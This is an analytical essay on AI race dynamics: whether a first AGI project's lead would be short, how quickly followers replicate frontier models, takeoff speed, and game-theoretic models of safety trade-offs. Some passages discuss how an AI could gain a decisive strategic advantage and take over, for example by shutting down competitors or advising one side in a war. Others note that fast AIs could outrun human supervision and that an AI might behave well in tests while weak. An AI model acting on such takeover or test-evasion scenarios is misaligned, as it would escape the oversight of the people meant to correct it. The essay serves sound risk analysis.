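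By the end, Hanson thought the dispute depended on how powerful insights into an AI's basic design are and how quickly people can find them. Twenty insights that each made a system twice as effective would improve it by a factor of about a million. He considered even this nowhere near enough for one project to overtake the world, and he saw no sign of such a series in AI research. Yudkowsky wrote that he had exhausted himself asking how much of the AI problem is large insights and how much is unavoidable detail. He still gave design far more weight than Hanson did, pointing out that four chimpanzees do not equal one human even though a chimpanzee's brain has a quarter of the volume of a human's.

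The first project's lead depends on both how many insights a rival needs and whether those insights circulate. Suppose a follower must find ten ideas in order, each taking 3.6 months on average. A lone rival still needs an average of 36 months of searching. The table gives the expected lead in months for rivals who start from nothing when the first project finishes, again with three months to build.

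| Rivals | One idea | Ten ideas, each rival working alone | Ten ideas, rivals sharing each at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| 30 | 4.2 | 20 | 4.2 |

If only one idea is missing, there is a good chance that one of thirty rivals will find it early. A single rival is much less likely to find ten ideas early, so extra rivals who work alone shorten the lead only slowly, and a project with ten secrets may be much safer. Hanson's many small improvements therefore bring followers close only if people share them. A short lead is most plausible if AGI depends on a single insight, as Yudkowsky's side of the debate tended to suppose, and many people are looking for it.

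Modern AI has mostly converged on a standard design, as Hanson expected. Nearly all the leading language models are transformers trained in similar stages on similar text. Yudkowsky was also right that the numbers inside one model are of little use to a model of a different design. But a language model answers in ordinary language, so developers can train a model of a different design on its answers. This practice, called distillation, lets a follower pick up some of the leader's skill without learning how the leader achieved it.

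### Publication

The easiest way for a second project to get the missing idea is to read about it. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) studied what happens when developers publish their code and findings freely. At the time, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their newest work at conferences and posted it online. The companies had a selfish reason to allow this, because the best young researchers wanted to show their ability and preferred employers that let them publish.

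Rivals do not all catch up as soon as an idea is published. Bostrom notes that copying an idea takes time and effort, so its originator may have an effective monopoly for a while even if it hides nothing. Companies also do original research partly to build the skill they need to use other people's results. A firm with plenty of computers but no experienced AI researchers might read about the missing idea the day it is published and still be unable to use it for a year.

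Bostrom still expects openness to make the race closer. If everybody has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their compute and data, and more of them can work near the frontier. He worries that a closer race would leave less room for safety. Suppose an AI is complete except for a control mechanism that needs another six months of work. A project with a comfortable lead can do that work, while a project with a rival close behind may have to skip it or be overtaken by somebody less careful. In a close race, a project is also more likely to fall behind if it uses a safe design that runs much more slowly than an unsafe one. He is therefore wary of full openness about code and science, though he favours openness about safety techniques and a project's goals.

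Bostrom also considers a hardware overhang. If every project works in secret, each must make all the discoveries itself, and a group twice as large has more than twice the chance of winning. If everything is public except one final insight, a group's chance may be roughly proportional to its size. A national project with 1,000 researchers competing against a hundred groups of ten would lose to one of them half the time if chances were proportional to size, but only about one time in a hundred if chances rose with the square of size. Bostrom concludes that when hardware is plentiful and a last algorithmic invention sets off rapid progress, openness makes it likelier that a small group will win. This is close to the old argument, but he makes it conditional, and he thought it unclear whether hardware or software would be the bottleneck.

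Some later events fit his account. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) cites the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who said in 2018 that the "openness and speed" of AI research had spread knowledge beyond a handful of elite researchers. Lee predicted the rise of Chinese companies, which later used that knowledge to compete with the American leaders.

But the leading developers now publish much less about how they train their best models, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that racing will promote secrecy. This secrecy weakens step 3 where it matters most to the argument, because a project that believes it has the missing idea, and that rivals could use it within months, has a strong reason not to publish it.

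### People, spies and proof that it works

Researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs. Bostrom counts the movement of staff and interns as an important way for ideas to spread, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Californian law generally prevents employers from barring staff from joining a competitor. Departing employees still can't legally take trade secrets, but it is hard to stop them from remembering which of ten approaches worked. One person can bring a simple insight to a rival, whereas bringing a recipe with hundreds of details may take a whole team. So if Byrnes is right that intelligence has a simple core, that core would be unusually hard to keep secret.

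A rival project can also steal the idea. Shulman and Armstrong, in a 2011 abstract on AI arms races, used the early nuclear powers to consider how far behind a rival state might be. The United States tested its first atomic bomb in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Soviet spies had infiltrated the American project extensively, and British scientists had formally taken part in it, so both countries had much of the idea from the start. They still tested their first bombs four and seven years after the United States.

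They spent much of that time getting uranium and plutonium and building the plants to process them. In a hardware overhang, the equivalent materials and equipment already exist. Shulman and Armstrong point out that nuclear weapons need rare materials and large specialised equipment, while AI research needs only skilled people and computers. The nuclear record is therefore a poor guide to how long followers would take if they already own all the hardware they need. It is a better guide if AGI needs one of the world's largest data centres, because a project that stole the idea would still face years of construction. A project that stole the finished system would avoid both searching for the idea and training the system.

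News that the first project has succeeded can help a rival work out the method, even if the method is kept secret. In August 1945 ten German nuclear scientists in British custody heard that an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima. Werner Heisenberg, a leader of Germany's wartime nuclear research, at first doubted the news and greatly overestimated how much uranium a bomb would need. Eight days later he gave the others a lecture that explained roughly how the bomb worked. His only new information was the fact of the explosion and what he heard on the news.

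In the model, proof of success lowers M, because researchers stop wondering whether an approach can work. It also raises n, because people working on other things join in. A first project that sold access to its AGI would give the whole world this proof and a working example to study.

### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

The replication of OpenAI's o1 is a recent case in which a follower had the hardware but needed the idea. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024. It had trained the model to reason at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. OpenAI reported that o1 improved with more of this training and with more time to reason, but it did not publish the training method and hid the model's raw reasoning from users.

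DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a model called R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's preview. R1 roughly matched o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek published R1's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, and a paper explaining the method. It had built R1 on its own earlier model, V3. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train, about a sixth of its estimate for GPT-4, a model from early 2023.

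This comes close to what the old argument predicts. DeepSeek knew it could be done, had a broad hint about how, and already had enough chips, and it needed only months. But the full delay was probably longer than 130 days. Press reports of a breakthrough in reasoning at OpenAI go back to November 2023, and if OpenAI had the main idea by then, R1 came 14 months later. DeepSeek may also have been working on the problem before it saw o1. And it was a substantial company, with some of China's best AI researchers and thousands of chips.

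R1 also matched o1 better on tests than in practical use. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They rate the Chinese models of mid-2026, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, much higher, which can do many of the programming and office tasks that made Anthropic's models a commercial success.

### Measured gaps

Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, gives an idea of how long the richest developers stay ahead of each other. The table shows, for each model that led the index from August 2025 to 28 May 2026, how many days passed before another developer's model reached its score.

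| Leading model | Released | Score | Until another developer matched it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 103 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | 23 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | 154.2 | 56 days |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | 14 days |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 19 February 2026 | 156.6 | 14 days |
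| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 | more than 84 days |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 23 April 2026 | 159.4 | more than 35 days |

Many of these differences are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI's range for GPT-5.4 Pro is 155 to 165, so some changes of leader may be noise. Still, developers generally match each other within weeks or a few months.

Most research on followers compares the best closed models, which people can use only through their developer, with the best open-weight models, which anybody can download and run. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI took the best open-weight model so far and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model's estimated score must exceed the closed model's. An earlier Epoch AI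 analysis found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' hacking skill on 70 short tasks and on attacks against simulated computer networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open model GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On the 32-step attack, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It estimates the overall gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released from January to September 2025.

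For comparison, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measures GLM-5.3 against earlier closed models on Epoch AI's cyber index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test in which models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it.

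| Source | Comparison | Date | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Index of many benchmarks | January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Cyber tasks and attacks | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | 2026 | about 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber index | autumn 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |

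These figures may be too low. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily for public tests. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Closed developers also hold back some of their strongest models, and outsiders can't measure how far ahead those are.

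Other errors make followers look slower than they are. People who run private tests often use open models through third-party hosts, which may degrade the models' performance. Developers also wait before they release weights. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese report on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, these delays have grown, and the reasons for them have shifted from safety checks towards business. Meta took 96 days to release the weights of Llama 3.1. Part of a four-month lag might therefore be time when the follower already had the model but had not released it.

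The lag may now be growing. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published by Tom's Hardware in late November 2026, put the usual gap at three to six months and suggested it could reach nine for Chinese developers, who make most of the best open models. The United States had made it harder for them to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia, and American developers had strengthened their defences against distillation.

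### Rivals with data centres

Gaps of a few weeks between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are weak evidence for the overhang argument. These companies all have enormous clusters, draw on the same pool of researchers and use broadly similar methods. They would probably be close together even if progress depended entirely on hardware, because they buy similar chips in similar quantities. If the overhang premise is right, actors with ordinary amounts of hardware should also catch up soon after an idea appears.

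The open-weight developers are a better test because several use far less compute than the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 operations. In January 2026 the model scored slightly higher than Grok 4 had six and a half months earlier. Epoch AI estimates, more speculatively, that Grok 4 used 86 times as much compute. At the chip performance and rent assumed for the $900 million run above, Kimi K2.5's final training would have cost about $10 million, which many universities and medium-sized companies could afford.

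They might not have been able to produce the model, because Moonshot also paid for staff and experiments. Followers may also have saved a great deal of work by learning from the leaders' models. In July 2026, within a week of Kimi K3's release, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were distilling American models illicitly. Several leading Chinese developers deny that their progress came from distillation. If it did, their cheap training runs depended partly on the leaders' big ones, and so on the leaders' hardware.

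The chip restrictions are also evidence against a complete overhang, in which followers would already have all the hardware they need. According to Tom's Hardware, Reuters reported that Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, had postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. If the report is right, a shortage of compute still causes some of the followers' delay, along with missing ideas and building time.

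We can't tell these causes apart by the length of a lag. A six-month lag in the table might consist of three months working out an idea and three months training, which would fit the old argument. But the idea could also have been public from the start, with the project waiting six months for chips, which would contradict that argument. Records of chip purchases and research, and the dates of first experiments, would distinguish the two cases, but companies rarely publish them.

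### From benchmarks to AGI

Followers are much closer to the leader in some skills than in others, so a six-month lag on today's benchmarks does not mean that a follower would reach AGI six months after the leader. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research. But in tests by the British and American governments' AI institutes, its predecessor, Kimi K3, was far behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. A model trained on another model's answers might do well on common tasks and badly on rare, difficult ones.

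An AGI must be able to do most cognitive work, so a follower can't build one by mastering only the skills that are easiest to copy. The skills in which it lags furthest may determine when it gets there. RedMonk's analysis uses a standard closer to this, whether models are good enough for real work. It puts closed models at that point in November 2025 and open models there between April and July 2026, five to eight months later.

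The measurements also come from a period when all the developers already knew the basic method. They show how quickly companies copy improvements to language models, but they are little help in estimating how long it would take to rediscover something like Byrnes's brain-like algorithm. They therefore provide information about the model's b, but almost none about M.

Followers have also been able to see what the leader's product did, test their own models against it and perhaps train on its answers. They could do none of this if a project reached AGI and used it only inside the company. Rivals would then have to find the idea themselves, hire somebody who knew it or steal it, and they might not know there was anything to look for.

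## Whether a short lead could still decide the outcome

A hardware overhang shortens the first project's lead, but it also lets that project run many fast copies of its AGI to develop better AI. Followers might therefore arrive soon after the leader, as claimed in step 4, but still too late to affect the outcome.

Shulman and Armstrong made this argument in their 2011 abstract. They imagined a state that has sole access to advanced AI for a few months or years and then starts an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems at an ever faster rate. Rivals a few months behind could then be "many technological generations behind" until they had intelligence explosions of their own.

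A lead of one generation in military technology is rarely decisive. A state whose drones are slightly worse than its rival's can still defend itself with older weapons, including nuclear ones. Shulman and Armstrong thought a gap of many generations was much more likely to let the leading power safely disarm nuclear-armed rivals.

### From months to multiples

The same calendar lead can produce a small or a large capability lead, depending on how fast capability grows. If capability doubles every d months on some measure, and the follower goes through the same stages as the leader L months later, then

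capability lead = 2^(L/d).

If capability doubles every year, a project with a six-month lead is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If capability doubles every two weeks, the same lead contains 13 doublings, which makes the leader about 8,000 times as capable.

| Capability doubles every | One-month lead | Three-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
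| 3 months | 1.3 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 month | 2 | 8 | 64 |
| 2 weeks | 4.5 | 90 | 8,000 |

An overhang may reduce both the lead, L, and the doubling time, d. Suppose that without one, the leader would be two years ahead and capability would double yearly, so the leader would be four times as capable as its rivals. If an overhang cut the lead to three months but also cut the doubling time to two weeks, the leader would be about 90 times as capable, even though its rivals were much closer in time. If it cut the doubling time only to six months, the leader would be about 1.4 times as capable, and the overhang would have helped the followers.

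It is hard to say what being 8,000 times ahead would mean in practice, because a large multiple in speed or in the number of copies may bring a much smaller advantage in what the systems can achieve. The philosopher David Thorstad points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the number of transistors in the best circuits grew 33 million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

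The formula also assumes steady doubling. If each advance makes the next one harder, doublings take longer and the follower closes the gap in relative terms. If doublings keep getting faster, the relative gap widens. As an extreme case, suppose the leader's capability is inversely proportional to the time left before some fixed date, and a follower is one week behind. A week before the date, the leader is twice as capable as the follower. A day before, it is eight times as capable, and an hour before, 169 times. Real capability can't grow to infinity, but a period of accelerating growth could make a very short lead matter.

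Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes a takeoff in which a seven-day lead grows into a large technological gap, and the leading AI can then shut down or restrict any competitor. He calls this a local takeoff, in which one project's capability rises faster than the rest of the world can match. In his opposite scenario, a global takeoff, AIs are similar enough to trade improvements, and most of each AI's progress comes from work done elsewhere. Growth could be just as fast, but no AI would get far ahead.

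Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with China, whose economy was growing at about 8% a year when Australia's was growing at 3%, because China could cheaply import knowledge that other countries had already produced. Chimpanzees could not catch up with early humans in this way, because human genetic improvements did not spread to them. In the six-month example, the follower likewise gets none of the leader's improvements. A follower that could buy, copy or steal them during the takeoff would not have to repeat every stage at the leader's pace.

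### Comparing the lead with the takeoff

Whether a lead is short depends on the length of the takeoff, the time from the first AGI to systems far beyond human ability. If the lead is longer than the takeoff, the leader finishes its takeoff before the follower's begins. The table covers leads of one month and two years, and takeoffs of two weeks and ten years.

| | Fast takeoff: two weeks | Slow takeoff: ten years |
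|---|---|---|
| **Short lead: one month** | The leader finishes two weeks before the follower starts. It has a very large advantage, but only for about a month. | The two projects take off almost together, and neither gets far ahead. |
| **Long lead: two years** | The leader finishes almost two years before the follower starts. | The takeoffs overlap for eight years. The leader stays ahead, perhaps by enough to dominate. |

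In chapter 5 of his 2014 book, Bostrom thinks it unlikely that two independent projects would go through a takeoff at the same time if it is over within days or weeks. If it takes decades, several could. If its length is somewhere in between, there could be one project or several. According to *Superintelligence* (2020), a blogger's summary of the chapter, a machine that reached strong superintelligence months before any other would have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to get its way against everybody else combined. It might then have time to deal with its potential competitors and become the only power in the world.

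Bostrom expected a takeoff lasting anywhere from minutes to years. In his account, the rate at which intelligence grows equals the quality-adjusted effort put into improving the system, divided by how hard the system is to improve. As the AI takes over more of the work, the effort rises with its intelligence. Thorstad describes one of Bostrom's models, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Most of that growth comes in the last month, so when the leader finished, a rival a month behind would still have nearly all of it ahead.

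*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo 2019, AI Impacts) argues that a slow takeoff might also produce a dominant project. Kokotajlo's opponents expect something like the Industrial Revolution, with many projects advancing together through trade and theft, and coalitions forming against the leader. Kokotajlo accepts that no country got far enough ahead in the Industrial Revolution to take over the world. But AI could make a lead of the same length more decisive. If technology advanced ten times as fast as usual, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress.

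### How far ahead is far enough?

Readers of Bostrom's book argued about whether a short lead could be decisive in the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group. One commenter discussed the claim that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that even this would give the team only a modest fraction of world output, and that a thousandfold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries.

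The leading AI companies are much larger than that now. One that spends $50 billion a year would need to become only 200 times as productive to match a billion-dollar team after its 10,000-fold increase. This would take about fifteen weeks if productivity doubled every two weeks, but nearly eight years if it doubled every year, during which the company's rivals would probably be growing too.

A project might not have to outproduce the world to control it. Another commenter, Joshua Fox, gave the example of Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire of millions with a few hundred Spanish soldiers. Others objected that the Spanish owed much of their success to disease and to local rebels who joined them. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could have human allies too, and might take over by advising one side in a war.

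Christiano thought governments were more likely to use force against an economically dominant company than the company was to seize the world's resources. He accepted that a sophisticated AI might do well in an all-out conflict with an unprepared world, but he would be surprised if the world were still unprepared once human-level AI looked plausible. He thought the danger of one project dominating depended on a rapid and unexpected jump in capability.

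A leader must also be willing to use its advantage. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, yet it did not use them to stop the Soviet programme. Shulman and Armstrong argue that after an intelligence explosion, a leading power could secure its monopoly with much less spending and far fewer deaths than the United States could have in the 1940s. That would remove one reason for restraint, but political and moral objections would remain.

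### Would growth be that fast?

Hanson doubts that a single project could grow so quickly by itself. In Yudkowsky's rough summary of Hanson's view, which Hanson had not confirmed, no single AI matters much beside an economy of billions of people. AI would gradually speed up the whole economy until it doubled every one to twelve months. At the fastest rate, a project a month behind everybody else would be half as productive, and it could catch up by buying what the others had learned.

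Thorstad's objections apply to any growth that is expected to last, whether in one project or many. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling only because the industry put in vastly more labour and capital, while its research productivity fell eighteen-fold. AI researchers would face the same problem, because good ideas become scarce whoever is looking for them. He also cites a 1960 projection that the world's population would become infinite in 2026, which was based on real growth that did not last.

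One slow part of a process can also hold up the rest. If nine-tenths of AI research became instantaneous and the remaining tenth took as long as before, research would be only ten times as fast. A six-month lead would then be worth at most five years of ordinary progress, which is far less than Bostrom's model allows. But five years is still a long time in AI. Thorstad argues mainly against machines becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and a project might gain a decisive advantage without machines that intelligent.

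A bottleneck would also let followers catch up. Suppose the leader becomes 1,000 times as capable in five months and then stops improving because it needs new chip factories. A rival six months behind will reach the same level about six months later. The leader has a large advantage during those months, but it can keep that advantage only by using it to do something with lasting effects.

### The feedback loop so far

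It might be possible to avoid the wait for factories. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a study for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider whether better software could keep progress accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. They argue that once AI can do all the work of AI researchers, it will soon be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones.

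One analysis estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance has halved about every six months. Software has probably improved faster than the number of researchers has grown. In the analysis's model, this means AI systems would improve their own software faster than new ideas became harder to find. The first systems to fully automate AI research could then produce far better ones within months.

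Those systems would still need computing power for experiments, and each new generation might take months to train. If training took three months, a project with a six-month lead could train only two generations before its rival started. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also make experiments cheaper and training faster. If training time fell to two weeks, six months would be enough for 13.

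*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates the current strength of this feedback. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort, which produces better algorithms. If a 1% improvement in algorithms leads through this loop to more than 1% of further improvement, progress accelerates even without more staff or computing power.

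They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, on which a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that 1% more effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point adds at least 15% to research effort. At 15%, a gain of 0.065 points raises effort by about 1%, which is enough to produce the next 1% gain in efficiency.

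The best available estimate of that last number is about 9%. Engineers at Anthropic reported in a survey that using its Claude models made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 16 points that Anthropic's models have gained since February 2025, when the benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. A 9% increase per point, compounded over 16 points, gives a factor of four. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated the benefit, and engineering is only part of research. So the loop has probably been too weak to sustain itself over this period.

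The effect may be stronger now than the average suggests. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit of each extra point is rising, and cite OpenAI's report in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. In a 2026 note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

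Eth and Davidson measure research effort by the number of human researchers, while Cunningham and colleagues also count the computing power used for experiments, which has grown about threefold a year. If some past software progress came from that extra computing power, automated researchers working with a fixed stock of chips will achieve less than Eth and Davidson expect. There is too little evidence to say how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments.

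Even a real acceleration might be brief. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, and many observers think such agents have so far reached only the low-hanging fruit. Suppose training an AI involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if the cost of that process falls to zero, training as a whole will be only twice as efficient.

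AI might also get much better at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, without improving as fast at anything else. A project with this kind of lead could be many generations ahead in algorithms and still be unable to outwit a government or defeat an army.

The leader's computing power may limit how much it gains from better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many algorithmic improvements help most in very large training runs. If so, a leader with a fixed amount of hardware would eventually run out of improvements it could use, but followers with less hardware would run out sooner. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found this kind of improvement only because they expected training runs to keep growing, and might have found other kinds if computing power had been fixed.

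For now, a lead of a few months gives a developer little advantage. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a developer four months behind needs about 1.4 times as much compute to get the same result. Cunningham and colleagues warn that under a self-sustaining acceleration, small differences in technical skill between companies could lead to large differences in power. That would require much faster growth than today's.

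### Stopping to make the system safe

The first project loses some of its lead if it pauses to make its AI safe. If capability doubles every two weeks, a project with a six-month lead is about 8,000 times as capable as its rival. After four months of safety work that did not make its system more capable, it would be only about 20 times as capable. After six months, it would have no lead left. If capability doubles every year, the same four months would reduce its advantage only from 1.4 times to 1.1 times. A pause therefore reduces the advantage most when takeoff is fast, which is also when mistakes are hardest to correct.

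The leader could ask its AIs to do the safety work at their own speed, but it would have to trust them. Shulman and Armstrong point out that more computing power allows AIs to think much faster than people or to run in very large numbers, and that either makes detailed human supervision infeasible. If the AIs do a year's work every week, a person who takes a day to review a plan holds up more than seven weeks of their work. An AI might also behave well in tests while it is weak and cause great harm once it is powerful.

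A leader with a large hardware surplus must either run its AIs slowly enough for people to check what they do, which lets rivals catch up, or use the full surplus and give up close supervision. Shulman and Armstrong expected the powers that were most optimistic or careless about the risks to be more likely to take the lead.

### Racing to the precipice

Two years later, they worked with Bostrom to turn the problem into a mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). They assume that the first AI will be so powerful that only the team that builds it matters, so in their model any lead, however short, decides the outcome.

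Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much ability matters compared with taking risks. When µ is 0.1, even the least able team can beat the most able one by being slightly less careful, but when µ is 10, skipping precautions makes little difference to who wins.

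Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. Suppose no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, and they all choose the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth es to it, so it gains εes/µ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now less likely to succeed, which costs it ε/n. At the equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, so

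s = µ/(en), or complete safety if µ is at least en.

The chance of disaster is 1 − s, where s is the safety level. Adding teams raises this chance because each team is less likely to win, and so expects to lose less from its own carelessness, while the benefit of cutting corners stays the same. With µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams take full precautions, but five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, which gives a 60% chance of disaster.

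Now suppose every team knows every other team's capability. Let Δ be the gap between the best team and the second best. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team could win by choosing a level just over Δ lower, but its AI would then succeed with a probability of about s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the second team. These values are equal when s = Δ/e, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving its rival a reason to undercut it. If e is 1, the chance of disaster is 50% when the gap is 0.5 and 90% when the gap is 0.1.

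Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability. The table gives the chance of disaster in all three cases, calculated from their formulas with µ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 1 | 80% | 82% | 82% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

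Information about where teams stand increases the danger because some teams learn that they can win only by taking risks. A team that knows it is weak has good reason to cut corners on safety, and so does a leader that sees a close rival. If no team knows where it stands, they all choose the same intermediate level of safety, or complete safety if capability matters enough.

Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely, but it can make it less likely when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 4.7% to 4.0%.

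A hardware overhang would probably make the race more dangerous. It would add teams, and their capabilities would be close if they all had enough hardware and the same published ideas. In the model, this means a higher n and a lower µ. Less enmity between teams would reduce the danger, as the last row of the table shows, and so would mergers.

The percentages depend on the assumption that a momentary lead is enough to win. In a slow takeoff, a team that finished a month behind could still compete, so teams would have less reason to take a serious risk of disaster to come first. The model also assumes that teams know how dangerous their own shortcuts are. A team that underestimated the danger would choose even less safety than in the equilibrium, and would be more likely to win.

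## How the resources needed to build dangerous AI fall over time

*Racing to the Precipice* models a race between a fixed number of teams. According to step 5 of the old argument, the number of teams keeps growing, because building AGI takes less and less compute and so comes within reach of poorer or less skilled groups. Even if the first project could hold off all its current rivals, it would then face new ones every year.

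Yudkowsky once joked about a Moore's Law of Mad Science, under which the "minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world" drops by one point every 18 months. *Is Moore's Law for Mad Science Inevitable?*, an essay on a futurist's website, quotes the line without a source and treats it as tongue-in-cheek. Nobody has measured such a rate, but the joke illustrates how a slowly falling threshold can let many more people meet it. IQ scores average 100 with a standard deviation of 15, so if the minimum were 160, about 250,000 of the world's 8 billion people would reach it. After 22.5 years the minimum would be 145, and about 11 million people would reach it.

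Yudkowsky (2006) gave a more serious version in a chapter drafted for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He proposed asking how much understanding AI's builders need, instead of how much hardware. They need less understanding as hardware improves. Evolution is the extreme case, since it produced human intelligence with no understanding and an enormous amount of brute force. Better hardware likewise lets researchers combine methods they barely understand until something works. But it does not help them give the resulting AI good goals, so he feared that Moore's Law would make it easier to build AI without making it safe.

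This fits awkwardly with step 1 of the argument, because it allows a rich project to reach AGI first by brute force. In 2006, Yudkowsky probably thought that hardware and insight can partly substitute for each other, which is more plausible than either extreme.

By the time he wrote *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky was describing the falling threshold in terms of computing power. In the essay's fourth point, he argues that because graphics chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms, five other actors will be able to destroy the world two years after the leading actor can. After that, he expects weaker and weaker actors, with ever-smaller shares of the world's computing power, to become able to build AGI. He concludes that humanity has to solve the safety problem within a time limit.

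Repeating Grok 4's training run in 100 days would occupy about 150,000 of the world's 16 million H100-equivalents, or 0.9%. If algorithmic efficiency and the stock of chips both triple each year, the same capability would need 0.1% of the stock after one year and 0.01% after two. But 0.01% of the larger stock is still about 17,000 H100-equivalents. Much of the fall in the percentage comes from growth in the total stock, which helps a weak actor only if it can get some of the new chips.

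### The price of a fixed capability

A weak actor has to find the money, so the cost of training is a better measure than the share of the world's chips. It falls for two reasons. Hardware gets cheaper, and better methods need less of it. Let h be the factor by which a dollar buys more computation each year, and a the factor by which algorithmic efficiency improves. A capability that costs C₀ to train today will cost

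C₀ / (h × a)^t

after t years. The time until the cost has fallen to C₁ is

ln(C₀/C₁) / ln(h × a).

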